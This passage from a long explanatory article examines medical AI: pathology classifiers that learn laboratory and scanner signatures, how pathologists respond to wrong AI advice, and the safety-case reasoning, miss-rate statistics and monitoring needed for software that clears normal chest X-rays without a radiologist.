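Doctors disagree about who should be responsible for harm from an AI's output. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. The Yale radiologist Mezrich explained in Health Imaging that US law treats AI that supports a radiologist's decision as her tool rather than a colleague. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2020) found courts reluctant to hold developers liable, though the law may have changed since.

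The lack of an explanation probably makes it more likely that the radiologist, rather than the manufacturer, will be held liable for the error. A court decides whether she was negligent by asking whether a competent colleague would have seen the bleed, and experts can discuss this without knowing anything about the network. A patient who sues the manufacturer usually has to show that the product was defective, which is difficult if all anyone can say is that millions of weights produced a low score. However, a miss rate far above the advertised one would be evidence of a defect even if nobody could explain the individual error.

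The radiologist can do little to prevent an AI tool's next error, because she can't retrain it and usually can't change its threshold. It would be fairer to hold each party responsible for what it could have known or done. The manufacturer can disclose test results and known weaknesses. The hospital can test the tool on its own patients, tell radiologists the error rates and give them time to check the flags. The radiologist is still responsible for looking at the image.

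A court could divide responsibility this way only if it knew what the radiologist saw before she made her decision. Some radiologists in the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues said that AI results arrived late, and one feared that the tool "could potentially 'frame' me". Some hospitals keep AI findings permanently with the images. If a correct flag appears after the radiologist has signed her report, someone reading the file later may conclude that she saw it and overruled it, unless the hospital also recorded when the flag arrived.

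## Pathology classifiers that recognise the laboratory

Networks that read tissue slides can take the same shortcut as the pneumonia networks that recognised the hospital. Each laboratory leaves traces in the colour and texture of its slides. If one laboratory's patients have a certain mutation more often than another's, a network can use those traces to predict the mutation. Researchers showed this for a large public cancer archive in 2021, and the traces are still easy to detect in 2026 models.

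### From a glass slide to one score

To prepare a slide, technicians preserve a piece of tissue, cut a very thin section from it and stain the section with haematoxylin (blue-purple) and eosin (pink). A scanner then photographs the section through a microscope. At half a micrometre per pixel, a piece of tissue 15 mm square gives an image of 30,000 by 30,000 pixels, more than 800 times as many pixels as Inspectra CXR uses for a chest X-ray.

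An image of that size is too large for an ordinary network to process at once. Akebli and Della Mea (2026) use a common solution in *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*. Their software cuts the slide into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels (about 3,400 for the 15 mm piece) and discards empty and blurred ones. A foundation model, already trained on a huge collection of slides, turns each remaining tile into a vector of 384 to 2,048 numbers. The software averages these vectors, and a small network converts the average into a score for the whole slide.

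A classifier's error is harder to locate on a pathology slide than on an X-ray. A radiologist can look at the whole film and see what the classifier may have overlooked, whereas a wrong score for a slide could come from any of thousands of tiles. Often only the slide as a whole is labelled, so nobody has recorded which tiles contain the tumour.

Averaging also weakens the signal from the disease more than the laboratory's traces. Suppose 30 of 3,000 tiles contain tumour, and a tumour raises one number in a tile's vector by 10. The slide's average for that number rises by only 0.1. A slightly darker stain that raises the same number by 0.2 in every tile raises the average by 0.2, twice as much as the tumour does. A heatmap would do little to reveal this error, because the stain is everywhere on the slide.

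Many classifiers give suspicious tiles more weight so that a small tumour isn't lost in the average. However, laboratories occasionally leave a scrap of another patient's tissue, called a floater, on a slide. Averaging all the tiles equally would dilute the floater's effect, but a classifier that concentrates on suspicious tiles could base its answer on the wrong patient's tissue. If bladder tissue lands on a prostate slide, a pathologist knows that it doesn't belong there, but a classifier trained only on prostate slides has never had to make that distinction.

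### Site signatures in a cancer archive

The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA) is a public archive of more than 20,000 digital slides from 24 types of tumour. Many hospitals contributed the tissue, and researchers have trained a large share of pathology networks on the archive. In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks to identify which site had submitted a slide, using data from more than 3,000 patients with six types of cancer. The average AUROC ranged from 0.964 for one type of lung cancer to 0.998 for one type of kidney cancer.

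Sites also treat different patients, so the networks might have recognised the patients' tumours rather than the laboratory's work. To check this, the researchers trained another network to predict the site from clinical facts such as age, ancestry and tumour stage. Its average AUROC was only 0.623. *Biased data, biased AI* also suggests that networks recognise the laboratory's work. The study used 8,579 slides from the archive, which came from more than 140 institutions. Features from a network trained only on non-medical pictures were enough to identify a slide's institution with 70% accuracy.

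The usual remedy is colour normalization, which adjusts every slide's colours towards a common standard. Howard and colleagues tried several versions. Each made the site somewhat harder to predict, but the average AUROC stayed above 0.85 for every cancer. Converting the slides to greyscale did not remove the signature either.

Normalization failed because it reduced some of the differences in average colour between sites, but colour is only part of a site's signature. It had little effect on texture, meaning how each pixel's brightness relates to its neighbours'. Texture can reflect how a laboratory preserved the tissue, which scanner it used and how strongly it compressed the file. Texture also reflects how the tumour's cells are arranged, so removing the differences between sites would probably remove signs of disease too.

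In a controlled experiment, the researchers also digitally added a staining artefact to 23 of 69 slides from a single hospital, the University of Pittsburgh. A network then separated the altered slides from the rest perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, and reached 0.934 after the slides were converted to greyscale. These figures resemble those for real sites, which suggests that staining accounts for much of the signature, though it doesn't exclude other causes.

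### Keeping each site on one side of the split

The signature matters if it inflates the accuracy that developers report. Developers often test a network by dividing the patients into three groups, training on two and testing on the third, and repeating until each group has been the test group. If the groups are random, nearly every site has patients in both the training and test data, so the shortcut works on the test data too.

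Howard and colleagues repeated the test with every site confined to one group. An optimisation program chose which sites to put together, so that each group had a similar share of patients with the mutation or other feature. They did this for 58 features. On average, the AUROC fell by 0.069. Of the 56 features that networks could predict when the sites were mixed, 20 were no longer detectable when the sites were separate. Some examples:

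| Feature | Cancer | AUROC, sites mixed | AUROC, sites separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry | Breast | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| RHOA mutation | Head and neck | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| RNF43 mutation | Colorectal | 0.688 | 0.494 |
| No progression for three years | Lung (squamous) | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Mucinous type | Colorectal | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Predictions of features that pathologists can see under the microscope mostly stayed accurate, including tumour grade and the difference between the two main types of breast cancer. So did predictions of several mutations, such as BRAF mutations in colorectal cancer. The method therefore helps separate predictions that are probably based on tissue from those that may depend on recognising the laboratory. It requires a record of where each slide came from, but no new data.

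A fall doesn't prove that the network used the stain. The researchers acknowledge that results for some of the rarer mutations could change by chance. A real biological association that exists at only one site would also disappear. For ancestry, they looked for more direct evidence in slides from the University of Chicago, the only site where most of the breast cancer patients had African ancestry. Networks trained with the sites mixed were more likely to predict African ancestry wrongly there than networks trained with the sites separate. This would be expected if they had learned the Chicago stain, but only three of the 20 patients had European ancestry.

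The ancestry result also raises a concern about fairness. Women with African ancestry have a worse prognosis in breast cancer, partly because of delayed or inadequate treatment. A network that infers ancestry from the stain could build this disadvantage into its predictions. Howard and colleagues add that a model may keep such a bias even if it passes external validation.

### Foundation models across laboratories and scanners

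Developers hoped that foundation models, which learn from up to millions of slides, would ignore differences between laboratories. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of them on 2,000 tiles from TCGA, covering five cancers and five centres. A simple classifier trained on the models' vectors identified the centre with an accuracy of 93% to 99%, and the cancer with 69% to 83%. (Some tiles may not contain enough information to identify the cancer at all.)

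The researchers then traced the errors of an even simpler classifier, which gives a tile the most common label among the most similar training tiles. This let them identify exactly which training tiles led to each wrong label. If the centre made no difference, a fifth of these tiles would come from the same centre as the misclassified tile. For Phikon-v2, one of the ten models, the closest of them came from the same centre in more than 95% of cases. Few studies trace errors this closely, and it was possible here only because the classifier works by looking up a tile's neighbours. For a more common type of classifier, de Jong and colleagues could show only that it tended to fail on the same tiles, which might simply be difficult ones.

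Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, compared 20 models with a measure that gives every tile its own value. Take a tumour tile from hospital A. The software finds the five most similar tumour tiles from other hospitals and the five most similar normal tiles from hospital A. If *d*₁ is the average distance to the tumour tiles and *d*₂ the average distance to the normal tiles, the margin is

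(*d*₂ − *d*₁) / (*d*₂ + *d*₁)

With distances of 0.3 to the tumour tiles and 0.2 to the normal ones, the margin is −0.1 / 0.5 = −0.2. A negative margin means the model places the tile closer to healthy tissue from the same hospital than to the same disease from elsewhere.

On 20,400 tiles from Camelyon, a tumour-detection collection, the median margin ranged from −0.44 to 0.20 and was positive for 13 of the 20 models. But every model placed some tiles by hospital, and the share of tiles without a positive margin ranged from 9% for the best model to 99% for the worst. Medians were higher on two other collections, but for every model the average margin of the worst tenth of tiles was still negative.

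A network trained on everyday photographs had a median of 0.05 on Camelyon, higher than 11 of the 20 pathology models, but it identified tumours less accurately than any of them. A model can be less sensitive to the laboratory partly because it picks up less detail of every kind, so a developer has to look at both the median and the tumour accuracy.

Grisi and colleagues also trained classifiers on data in which the hospital was increasingly correlated with the diagnosis, and those built on models with low margins lost more accuracy. The rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.93 at hospitals represented in the training data and between 0.64 and 0.85 at others. For ranking models, however, the margin adds little to the much simpler test of how accurately the hospital can be predicted from the vectors. The margin also works only for a known factor such as the hospital.

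*Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) reports that earlier evaluations found the models' features encode the centre and the scanner more prominently than biology. The comparison of 20 models shows that this claim is too broad for the better ones.

### When the laboratory changes the diagnosis

The harm this does depends on the task. Akebli and Della Mea tested ten foundation models on two collections, training the final classifier without one centre or scanner and testing it on the one left out. One task was to tell tumour from benign tissue on 499 slides from patients with suspected colorectal cancer. The classifiers' AUROCs were at least 0.99 with all sources mixed and fell by no more than 0.01 on a new centre or scanner.

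The second task was to sort tiles from 583 breast slides into four kinds of tissue. Accuracy fell by 4 to 9 percentage points at a new centre and by 6 to 11 with a new scanner. The AUROC fell by less than 4 points, so a developer who reported only that figure would have missed most of the problem. Many of the errors concerned whether abnormal cells had invaded the surrounding tissue, which affects the stage of a cancer and its treatment. The share of non-invasive tiles that the classifier called invasive was:

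| Test tiles from | Virchow2 | Phikon-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Centres and scanners mixed | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| A new centre | 8.2% | 24.4% |
| A new scanner | 14.1% | 30.4% |

Virchow2 was the most robust model overall in this comparison and in that of de Jong and colleagues. In the comparison of 20 models, it came first on one collection but fifth and seventh on the others. Even with Virchow2, the error was five times as frequent on a new scanner. These figures are limited because the held-out groups differed in size and tissue mix, and because some of the breast slides came from TCGA, which several foundation models were trained on. That overlap would make the results look better than they should.

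Larger models do not reliably solve the problem. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) altered slides in 11 realistic ways. The 12 foundation models they tested withstood the changes better than older networks, but medium-sized foundation models did as well as the largest or better. Akebli and Della Mea also found no clear relation between model size and robustness.

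Adding varied training data seems to help more. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven models on soft tissue tumours, with controlled changes of stain and scanner. Some foundation models were encouragingly robust to these changes, particularly when the training data included a few slides with different staining. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (2025) changed the penalty used in the last stage of training, which made predictions of a lung cancer mutation more consistent between scanners without making them less accurate. A laboratory that buys a finished product can't change how it was trained, so it depends on the developer to make these improvements.

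### Ink, blur and compression

Artefacts that affect only some slides mislead a classifier if they correlate with the diagnosis. Pathologists often mark tumours in pen on the glass, and a network trained on such slides may learn to detect the ink, much as the pneumothorax network benefited from chest drains. *Pathology Foundation Models*, a review from May 2026, identifies pen marks and staining differences as shortcuts in CAMELYON16, a widely used public dataset. Howard and colleagues cite a study in which the degree of file compression was a strong confounder in TCGA.

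Developers often remove bad tiles before testing, which hides how a classifier would perform on them. Akebli and Della Mea discarded the blurriest fifth of tiles from both their training and test data. Their results therefore don't show what happens when a hospital's scanner is slightly out of focus over the only part of the slide that contains tumour.

### Scanning the same tissue twice

Pathology has one advantage over radiology in tracing errors. A laboratory can scan the same glass slide on a second machine, but nobody would X-ray a patient again just to check the software. *SCORPION* (2025), from the company Lunit, uses repeat scans to test classifiers. Its dataset contains 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five scanners. Because the tissue is identical, any difference between a classifier's five answers must come from the scanning.

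The same test could explain an individual error. If a classifier misses a tumour on one scan and finds it on another, a difference between the scans caused the error. Nobody has to guess which feature was responsible or edit it out of the image, as the researchers did with the markers on the COVID-19 X-rays. A laboratory could also stain a neighbouring section differently, although its cells would not be exactly the same. If the classifier is wrong every time, the cause may be the tissue itself, how the laboratory preserved it, or something in the network that neither test can reveal.

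Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) point out in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation* that evaluations rarely link a change in a model's performance to a specific, measurable property of the stain. Their protocol simulates staining conditions with known values, so a developer can see under which conditions a model begins to fail. A laboratory could then measure its own stain and compare it with the conditions the developer tested.

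### A liver cancer assistant that was sometimes wrong

Pathologists could in principle catch a classifier's errors, since they can examine the slide themselves. Kiani, Uyumazturk and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification*, tested this with the two most common cancers that arise in the liver, hepatocellular carcinoma and cholangiocarcinoma. Telling them apart matters because a liver transplant is a common treatment for hepatocellular carcinoma but is often ruled out for cholangiocarcinoma.

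The researchers trained a network on tiles from 20 TCGA slides and tested it on 80 slides from Stanford. Eleven pathologists diagnosed all 80 twice, at least two weeks apart, with the assistant available for half the slides the first time and for the other half the second time. To use the assistant, they first looked at the slide and then uploaded one or more regions they had chosen. It displayed a probability for each cancer and a heatmap.

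The pathologists were right in 89.8% of cases without the assistant and 91.4% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The assistant alone was right in 84.2%. The odds that a pathologist made the correct diagnosis were 4.3 times as high with correct advice as with no advice, and about a quarter as high with wrong advice. For a slide that a pathologist would get right 90% of the time unaided, this means an accuracy of about 97% with correct advice and 69% with wrong advice. The effect held for specialists and trainees, and for easy and difficult tumours.

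Kiani and colleagues also report a significant improvement among nine of the 11 pathologists. That analysis excludes the other two, who did not fit the researchers' categories of experience and whose accuracy fell from 96.9% to 93.1% with the assistant. The result for all 11 is therefore safer to rely on.

The heatmaps evidently did not prevent the harm, but they may have reduced it, since the experiment had no group without heatmaps for comparison. The harm also occurred even though the pathologists saw the slide before the assistant's answer. They recorded a diagnosis only after seeing that answer, so they could change their minds without noticing how much the assistant had influenced them.

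### Paige Prostate and the other authorised products

Few AI pathology products have reached the US market through the FDA. In an analysis announced by the software company GigHz (2026), its founder Pouyan Golshani and Mary Joseph examined 1,430 records in the FDA's public list of AI devices, up to December 2025. The FDA's pathology panel had reviewed nine of them (0.6%). Golshani and Joseph did not test why the number is so low. The panels don't correspond exactly to medical specialties, and the FDA says its list is incomplete.

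The FDA authorised one of these products, Paige Prostate, in September 2021. It searches scanned prostate biopsies for the area most likely to contain cancer, so that a pathologist who missed it can look again. In a study described in the FDA's announcement, 16 pathologists read 527 slide images, 171 with cancer and 356 without, once with the software and once on their own. With the software, they detected cancer on individual slides 7.3% more often on average, and their readings of benign slides were unaffected. The study did not measure the effect on patients' final diagnoses, which usually depend on several biopsies.

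The pathologist still makes the diagnosis, and can consider the patient's history and order further tests on the tissue. The FDA treated this as protection against the software's missed cancers and false alarms. The liver cancer experiment suggests that the protection is partial, because pathologists who had the slide in front of them still made more mistakes when the software was wrong. The average gain from using Paige Prostate doesn't show how often this happens with prostate biopsies. Finding out would require the pathologists' results on the slides that the software got wrong.

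## The safety case for clearing normal chest X-rays without a radiologist

The FDA authorised Paige Prostate on the expectation that a pathologist would examine every slide. In Europe, software may already issue the final report on a chest X-ray that no doctor has looked at. The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European approval for such a product, ChestLink, in March 2022. If ChestLink clears an X-ray that shows a tumour, no doctor is due to check the image. A hospital therefore needs a safety case before it switches the software on, and the hardest part to write is the one that deals with errors without a known cause.

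### How ChestLink works

Oxipit's ChestLink issues a normal report if it is highly confident that a chest X-ray shows no abnormality, and leaves every other X-ray to a radiologist. The company's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?* gives two reasons for this limit: radiologists often disagree about subtle findings, and they know the patient's history, which the software does not have. Oxipit says up to 80% of chest X-rays in primary care may be normal, and that ChestLink could take over up to 30% of a department's daily chest X-rays.

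The approval is a CE mark in Class IIb, the second highest of the European Union's four risk classes for medical devices. Oxipit calls it the first certificate for fully autonomous AI in medical imaging. Hardian Health's *Autonomous Radiology AI* calls it the first in radiology, a narrower claim that is easier to defend because the FDA had already authorised software in 2018 that reads photographs of the retina without a doctor.

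Oxipit recommends introducing ChestLink in three stages. The software first runs on a hospital's old X-rays to show what share it could clear. It then writes preliminary reports that staff check, and finally reports alone. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*, a clinic in Kaunas uses ChestLink for preventive check-ups of employees, drivers and people going to work abroad. The Swedish company Sectra now owns the product, as AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit* reports.

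At the time of the approval, Oxipit said that ChestLink had processed more than 500,000 X-rays at pilot sites with 99% sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors, according to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*. The two accuracy claims are hard to reconcile without knowing which errors Oxipit counted as clinically relevant. If 20% of the X-rays were abnormal and the 99% sensitivity applied to the whole set, ChestLink missed about 1,000 abnormal X-rays, and none of those misses could have been clinically relevant if Oxipit's claim is true.

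Two other commercial products that researchers have tested for this job were built to detect abnormalities rather than recognise a normal chest, and they treat an X-ray as normal if they find none. Lunit's product, tested in *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload*, scores ten abnormalities from 0 to 100, and the researchers defined normality as 100 minus the highest score. Broken ribs are not among the ten, so a chest with a broken rib could count as perfectly normal.

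### The Danish studies

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial tool, which AuntMinnie identifies as ChestLink, on X-rays of 1,529 patients from four hospitals around Copenhagen. Three chest radiologists established the correct answers. ChestLink recognised 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays (99.1%) and 616 of the 617 with a critical abnormality (99.8%). It cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all X-rays in the study.

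Ten of the 130 X-rays that ChestLink cleared were abnormal, or about one in 13. That sounds much worse than a sensitivity of 99.1%, but both figures describe the same ten errors. Many abnormalities in the study were harmless, and only one of the ten was critical. But the true rate of critical misses among cleared X-rays could be as high as about 4%, so the study is too small to show that clearing X-rays is safe.

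The original radiology reports had mentioned an abnormality in only 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones. The first figure probably understates how well the radiologists did, because they often leave out changes that don't matter.

The same group's second study made a fairer comparison by counting harmless changes as "unremarkable". For *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), the researchers used X-rays of 1,961 patients, 1,231 of them remarkable. Hall (2024), in *Could AI Help Mitigate Radiology Workloads for Unremarkable Chest X-Rays?*, identifies the software as a version of Annalise CXR, the product that Seah and colleagues had tested for pneumothorax. Clearing normal X-rays was not its approved use. Its manufacturer combined the scores for 85 findings by taking the highest one, and the researchers tried several thresholds:

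| Sensitivity | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Remarkable X-rays cleared by mistake | Share of cleared X-rays that were remarkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 | 1 | 0.6% |
| 99.0% | 344 | 12 | 3% |
| 98.0% | 385 | 25 | 6% |

The last two columns are calculated from the published sensitivities. Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% lets the AI clear 165 more unremarkable X-rays but adds 11 mistakes. Lowering it further to 98.0% clears only 41 more and adds about 12 more mistakes.

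To compare the kinds of mistakes, the researchers set the threshold so that the software missed 158 remarkable X-rays, as many as the radiology reports had. A radiologist who did not know which mistakes were the software's then graded how serious each one was. Of the software's misses, 27 were critical, compared with 14 of the radiologists'. Plesner says in RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) that this is probably because radiologists take the patient's situation into account, though the study did not test that explanation. These results imply that software that clears X-rays must miss fewer findings than a radiologist to be equally safe. At sensitivities of 95.4% or more, the software's critical misses were no more frequent than the radiologists'.

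The choice of threshold can determine whether the software misses a tumour. A 67-year-old woman had a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening of the lining of the lung. Her radiologist sent her for a CT scan, but the software would have cleared her X-ray at the 98.0% setting, though not at 99.0%. The researchers set these thresholds on the same images they used to measure the results, and a threshold can work badly at another hospital, as the hip fracture detector's did.

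### A year at five British hospital sites

*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests, which ran a later version of Annalise CXR for 12 months at five sites of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The trial was silent, meaning the software processed every X-ray in the background while radiologists worked as usual.

The software classified 12,422 (20%) of 63,083 X-rays from adults as normal. Going by the published percentages, language software used to sort the radiologists' reports labelled about 750 of these as abnormal. The researchers discounted 412 cases that it had labelled wrongly, and expert review then identified 31 clinically significant misses.

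Storey and colleagues report a significant miss rate of 0.05%, or 31 out of 63,083 X-rays. That total includes 50,661 X-rays that a radiologist would still read. For a patient whose X-ray the software clears, the relevant rate is 31 out of 12,422, or 0.25%, which is five times the published figure.

The trial also couldn't detect findings that both the software and the radiologist missed, because the experts reviewed only disagreements. But a patient whose tumour both miss is no worse off if the radiologist never looks. The 31 are the patients for whom the radiologist's reading made a difference, so their number roughly measures what a hospital would lose by giving it up.

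Storey and colleagues suggest that hospitals could have the cleared X-rays read later than the others, which is more cautious than how ChestLink is used. A radiologist would then still find most of the 31 abnormalities, but after a delay.

### Writing the safety case

Several standards set out how manufacturers and hospitals should argue that such software is safe. ISO 14971, the international standard for medical device risk management, requires the manufacturer to list hazards, estimate how likely and severe the resulting harm would be, reduce the risks and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

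England also has two mandatory standards for health IT. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. The current versions date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. In 2026, NHS England consulted on revising them. According to NHS guidance for hospitals, the manufacturer must share its safety case report, including any risks it expects the hospital to control. The hospital must then assess the risks of using the product in its own setting.

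None of these standards deals specifically with trained networks. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), from the University of York, provide a method for assuring the trained part of a system in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. The method has six stages, from defining the scope and the safety requirements through data, training and testing to deployment, and each stage comes with a template for the argument. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adapts the method to medicine.

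An English hospital that wants software to clear chest X-rays could begin its safety case by claiming that patients whose X-rays the software clears are as safe as if a radiologist had read them, but Storey's 31 patients contradict this. It could instead claim that its patients as a whole come to no more harm than before, because radiologists have more time for those whose X-rays the software doesn't clear. This claim is easier to defend, but the hospital would have to accept that some patients will be worse off.

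The safety claim has to specify a setting, for example adults referred by a general practitioner and X-rayed standing up, on three named machines, with one software version and one threshold. The setting determines how many patients have an abnormality that the software could miss. If 1% of people at a preventive check-up have a critical abnormality and the software detects 99% of those, it misses one patient in 10,000. In Plesner's 2023 study, 40% of patients had a critical abnormality, so the same sensitivity would mean missing 40 in 10,000.

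Next come the hazards, with a way of controlling each:

| Hazard | Possible control |
|---|---|
| The software overlooks a visible disease | A threshold with very high sensitivity, tested on local X-rays |
| The disease is not among the findings it scores | Exclude patients referred on suspicion of that disease |
| A new machine or software update lowers all scores | Stop clearing X-rays until staff have repeated the test |
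| A child's or bedside X-ray reaches the software | Filter images by the technical data stored with them |
| The referring doctor takes "normal" as final despite a persistent cough | Say in the report that no radiologist has read the X-ray |

The third hazard is more serious here than for software that assists a radiologist. A new machine that raises every score makes the software clear fewer X-rays, so the hospital loses some of the benefit. But if the machine lowers every score, as happened to the hip fracture detector and the edema networks at Stanford, some patients with disease score below the threshold and are sent home without a radiologist seeing their X-rays.

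The argument then links the controls to the claim, and each link needs evidence. A result for one product is weak evidence about another. A 2026 comparison of commercial devices for detecting lung cancer, summarised in EMJ's *Lung Cancer AI Detection Accuracy Varied Across Models*, found that the devices often flagged different patients. The hospital therefore can't use Storey's results for Annalise CXR to support a case for ChestLink.

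### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the hospital runs the software silently, a radiologist checks the first 1,000 X-rays it clears, and none has a significant abnormality. The true miss rate is probably not zero. If it is *p*, the chance of finding no misses among *n* cleared X-rays is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

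For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 1,000 cleared X-rays without a miss, the hospital can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 0.3%.

Showing that the rate of misses among cleared X-rays is below one in 1,000 requires 3,000 cleared X-rays without a miss. If the software clears a fifth of all X-rays, it has to process 15,000 to clear that many. One miss raises the requirement to about 4,700 cleared X-rays, and a second raises it to about 6,300.

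When some misses are found, the same kind of calculation gives a range for the miss rate. *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* uses it for radiologists' errors, where ten misses in 10,000 readings give a range of 0.5 to 1.8 per 1,000. Storey's 31 misses among 12,422 cleared X-rays give a range of about 1.7 to 3.5 per 1,000.

These bounds hold only if the test reliably caught misses and future X-rays resemble the ones tested. Oxipit's 500,000 X-rays would give a very low bound only if someone had compared every cleared X-ray with the patient's true diagnosis.

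### Where the misses fall

An overall miss rate also doesn't show who the missed patients are. In the following invented examples, the software clears 12,400 X-rays and makes 31 significant misses each time:

| Where the misses fall | Risk in the affected group | Misses elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all cleared X-rays | 0.25% of cleared X-rays | No separate group |
| On one machine, the source of 620 cleared X-rays | 5% of that machine's cleared X-rays | 0 |
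| In one disease, which 40 of the hospitals' patients have | 78% of patients with that disease | 0 |

A safety case that reports only the 0.25% rate would be the same in all three situations. In the second, one in 20 people cleared after an X-ray on that machine has a significant abnormality. In the third, a patient with one particular disease is much more likely to get a false all-clear than a correct warning.

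A hospital can test for the second situation because it knows which machine took each X-ray. To show a miss rate below 0.5% on each of ten machines, it needs about 600 cleared X-rays from each, with no misses, or 6,000 altogether. Testing by disease is harder, because the hospital must first think of the disease and then find enough patients who have it. To show that the software detects at least 95% of cases of one disease, it needs 59 patients with that disease and no misses among them. If one X-ray in 2,000 shows the disease, the hospital would have to collect about 118,000 X-rays, nearly twice as many as Storey and colleagues had from five sites in a year.

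If all 31 misses came from one machine and the hospital knew why, it could exclude that machine. The other 11,780 cleared X-rays would then contain no misses, so the upper bound on their miss rate would be 0.025%, a tenth of the original rate. The hospital should confirm this on new X-rays, since it picked out the machine after seeing the misses. If it doesn't know the cause, it can't exclude anything or tell whether the next software update or X-ray machine will make the problem worse.

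Storey and colleagues report that most of the missed findings were subtle or overlapped with other structures. This doesn't fully explain the misses, because software with a sensitivity of 97% must also have detected many subtle findings. The hospital would have to record the remaining risk as about one significant miss in 400 cleared X-rays, in patients it can't identify in advance.

### Compared with radiologists and with waiting

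Radiologists also miss findings. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared 25,104 X-rays from two institutions with the radiologists' reports and found 5,289 discrepancies. An outside radiologist reviewed these and identified 47 X-rays with a clinically relevant finding missing from the report. That is 0.19% of all the X-rays, nearly four times Storey's 0.05%.

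The radiologists had read every X-ray, including the difficult ones, whereas Storey's software cleared only the fifth it rated most normal and left the rest to radiologists. The comparison therefore does not show that the software is four times safer. The radiologists reading the rest would still miss findings at their usual rate, and the software's 31 misses would add to theirs.

The best reason to accept additional misses is that patients are already waiting for radiologists to read their X-rays. In a trial described in RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays*, radiologists took about 189 seconds to interpret a chest X-ray without AI. At that speed, not reading the 12,422 X-rays in Storey's figures would save roughly 650 hours, or 21 hours for each significant miss. The real saving is probably smaller, because normal X-rays take less time to read than others.

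Whether saving 21 hours of a radiologist's time is worth a missed finding depends on how she uses those hours. In the double-reading study, the outside radiologist found the 47 overlooked abnormalities in less than five hours, which suggests that second readings would be a very good use. A hospital that used a small part of the saved time for them might find more disease than it missed by letting software clear X-rays. But it could also do second readings without autonomous reporting, so their benefit supports autonomous reporting only if the hospital can't otherwise spare five hours.

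Faster reports alone may not help patients much. The LungIMPACT trial, run at five English hospital trusts, tested software that moved suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, found no significant effect on the path to a lung cancer diagnosis. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, says radiologists reported sooner but patients didn't get a diagnosis sooner. The trial changed only the order of reading, so it doesn't show what would happen if radiologists had a fifth fewer X-rays to read. Where patients wait weeks for a report, or where there is no radiologist at all, the software could be the better option even with its misses.

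### Conditions for withdrawal

The safety case should also state what would make the hospital stop using the software. For example, Vara, a Berlin company, announced European approval in September 2026 for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms without a radiologist. Vara says its monitoring system tracks equipment changes, daily performance, and the rates of detected cancers and of women called back, and returns a site to full reading by radiologists if these leave set limits.

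How well monitoring protects patients depends on how soon it reveals a failure. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* reports that radiologists who used Vara's software in its main study found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women. At a site that screens 1,000 women a month, the monthly number would vary between about two and 12 by chance alone, so missing one more cancer a month could go unnoticed for a long time. The Next Web also points out that the study tested the software as a support for radiologists, not a replacement, which would leave a gap in the evidence for a safety case that claims the software can work alone.

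For chest X-rays, the share that the software clears gives a faster signal and can be tracked without knowing the diagnoses. If the software normally clears 20% of 1,000 X-rays a week, chance alone will rarely take the share above 22.5%. A jump to 30% would suggest something has lowered the scores, and the hospital could stop clearing X-rays automatically that same week. However, the share would hardly change if the software began to miss a single rare disease.

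Radiologists have to reread some of the cleared X-rays to catch a rise in the software's miss rate. Suppose the software clears 1,000 a month, a radiologist rereads a random 50, and the miss rate rises tenfold, from 0.25% to 2.5%. The software now misses 25 patients a month, but there is a 28% chance that none of their X-rays is among the 50. A larger sample would catch the failure sooner but would use more of the time the software was supposed to save.

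### Whether the safety case needs an explanation

This safety case does not explain why the software clears a particular X-ray, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether it should. The philosopher Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine has never required explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Some treatments with a convincing rationale have turned out to be useless or harmful when researchers tested them. On this view, a hospital that rejected more accurate software because nobody could explain its decisions would be putting a preference for theories ahead of its patients' health.

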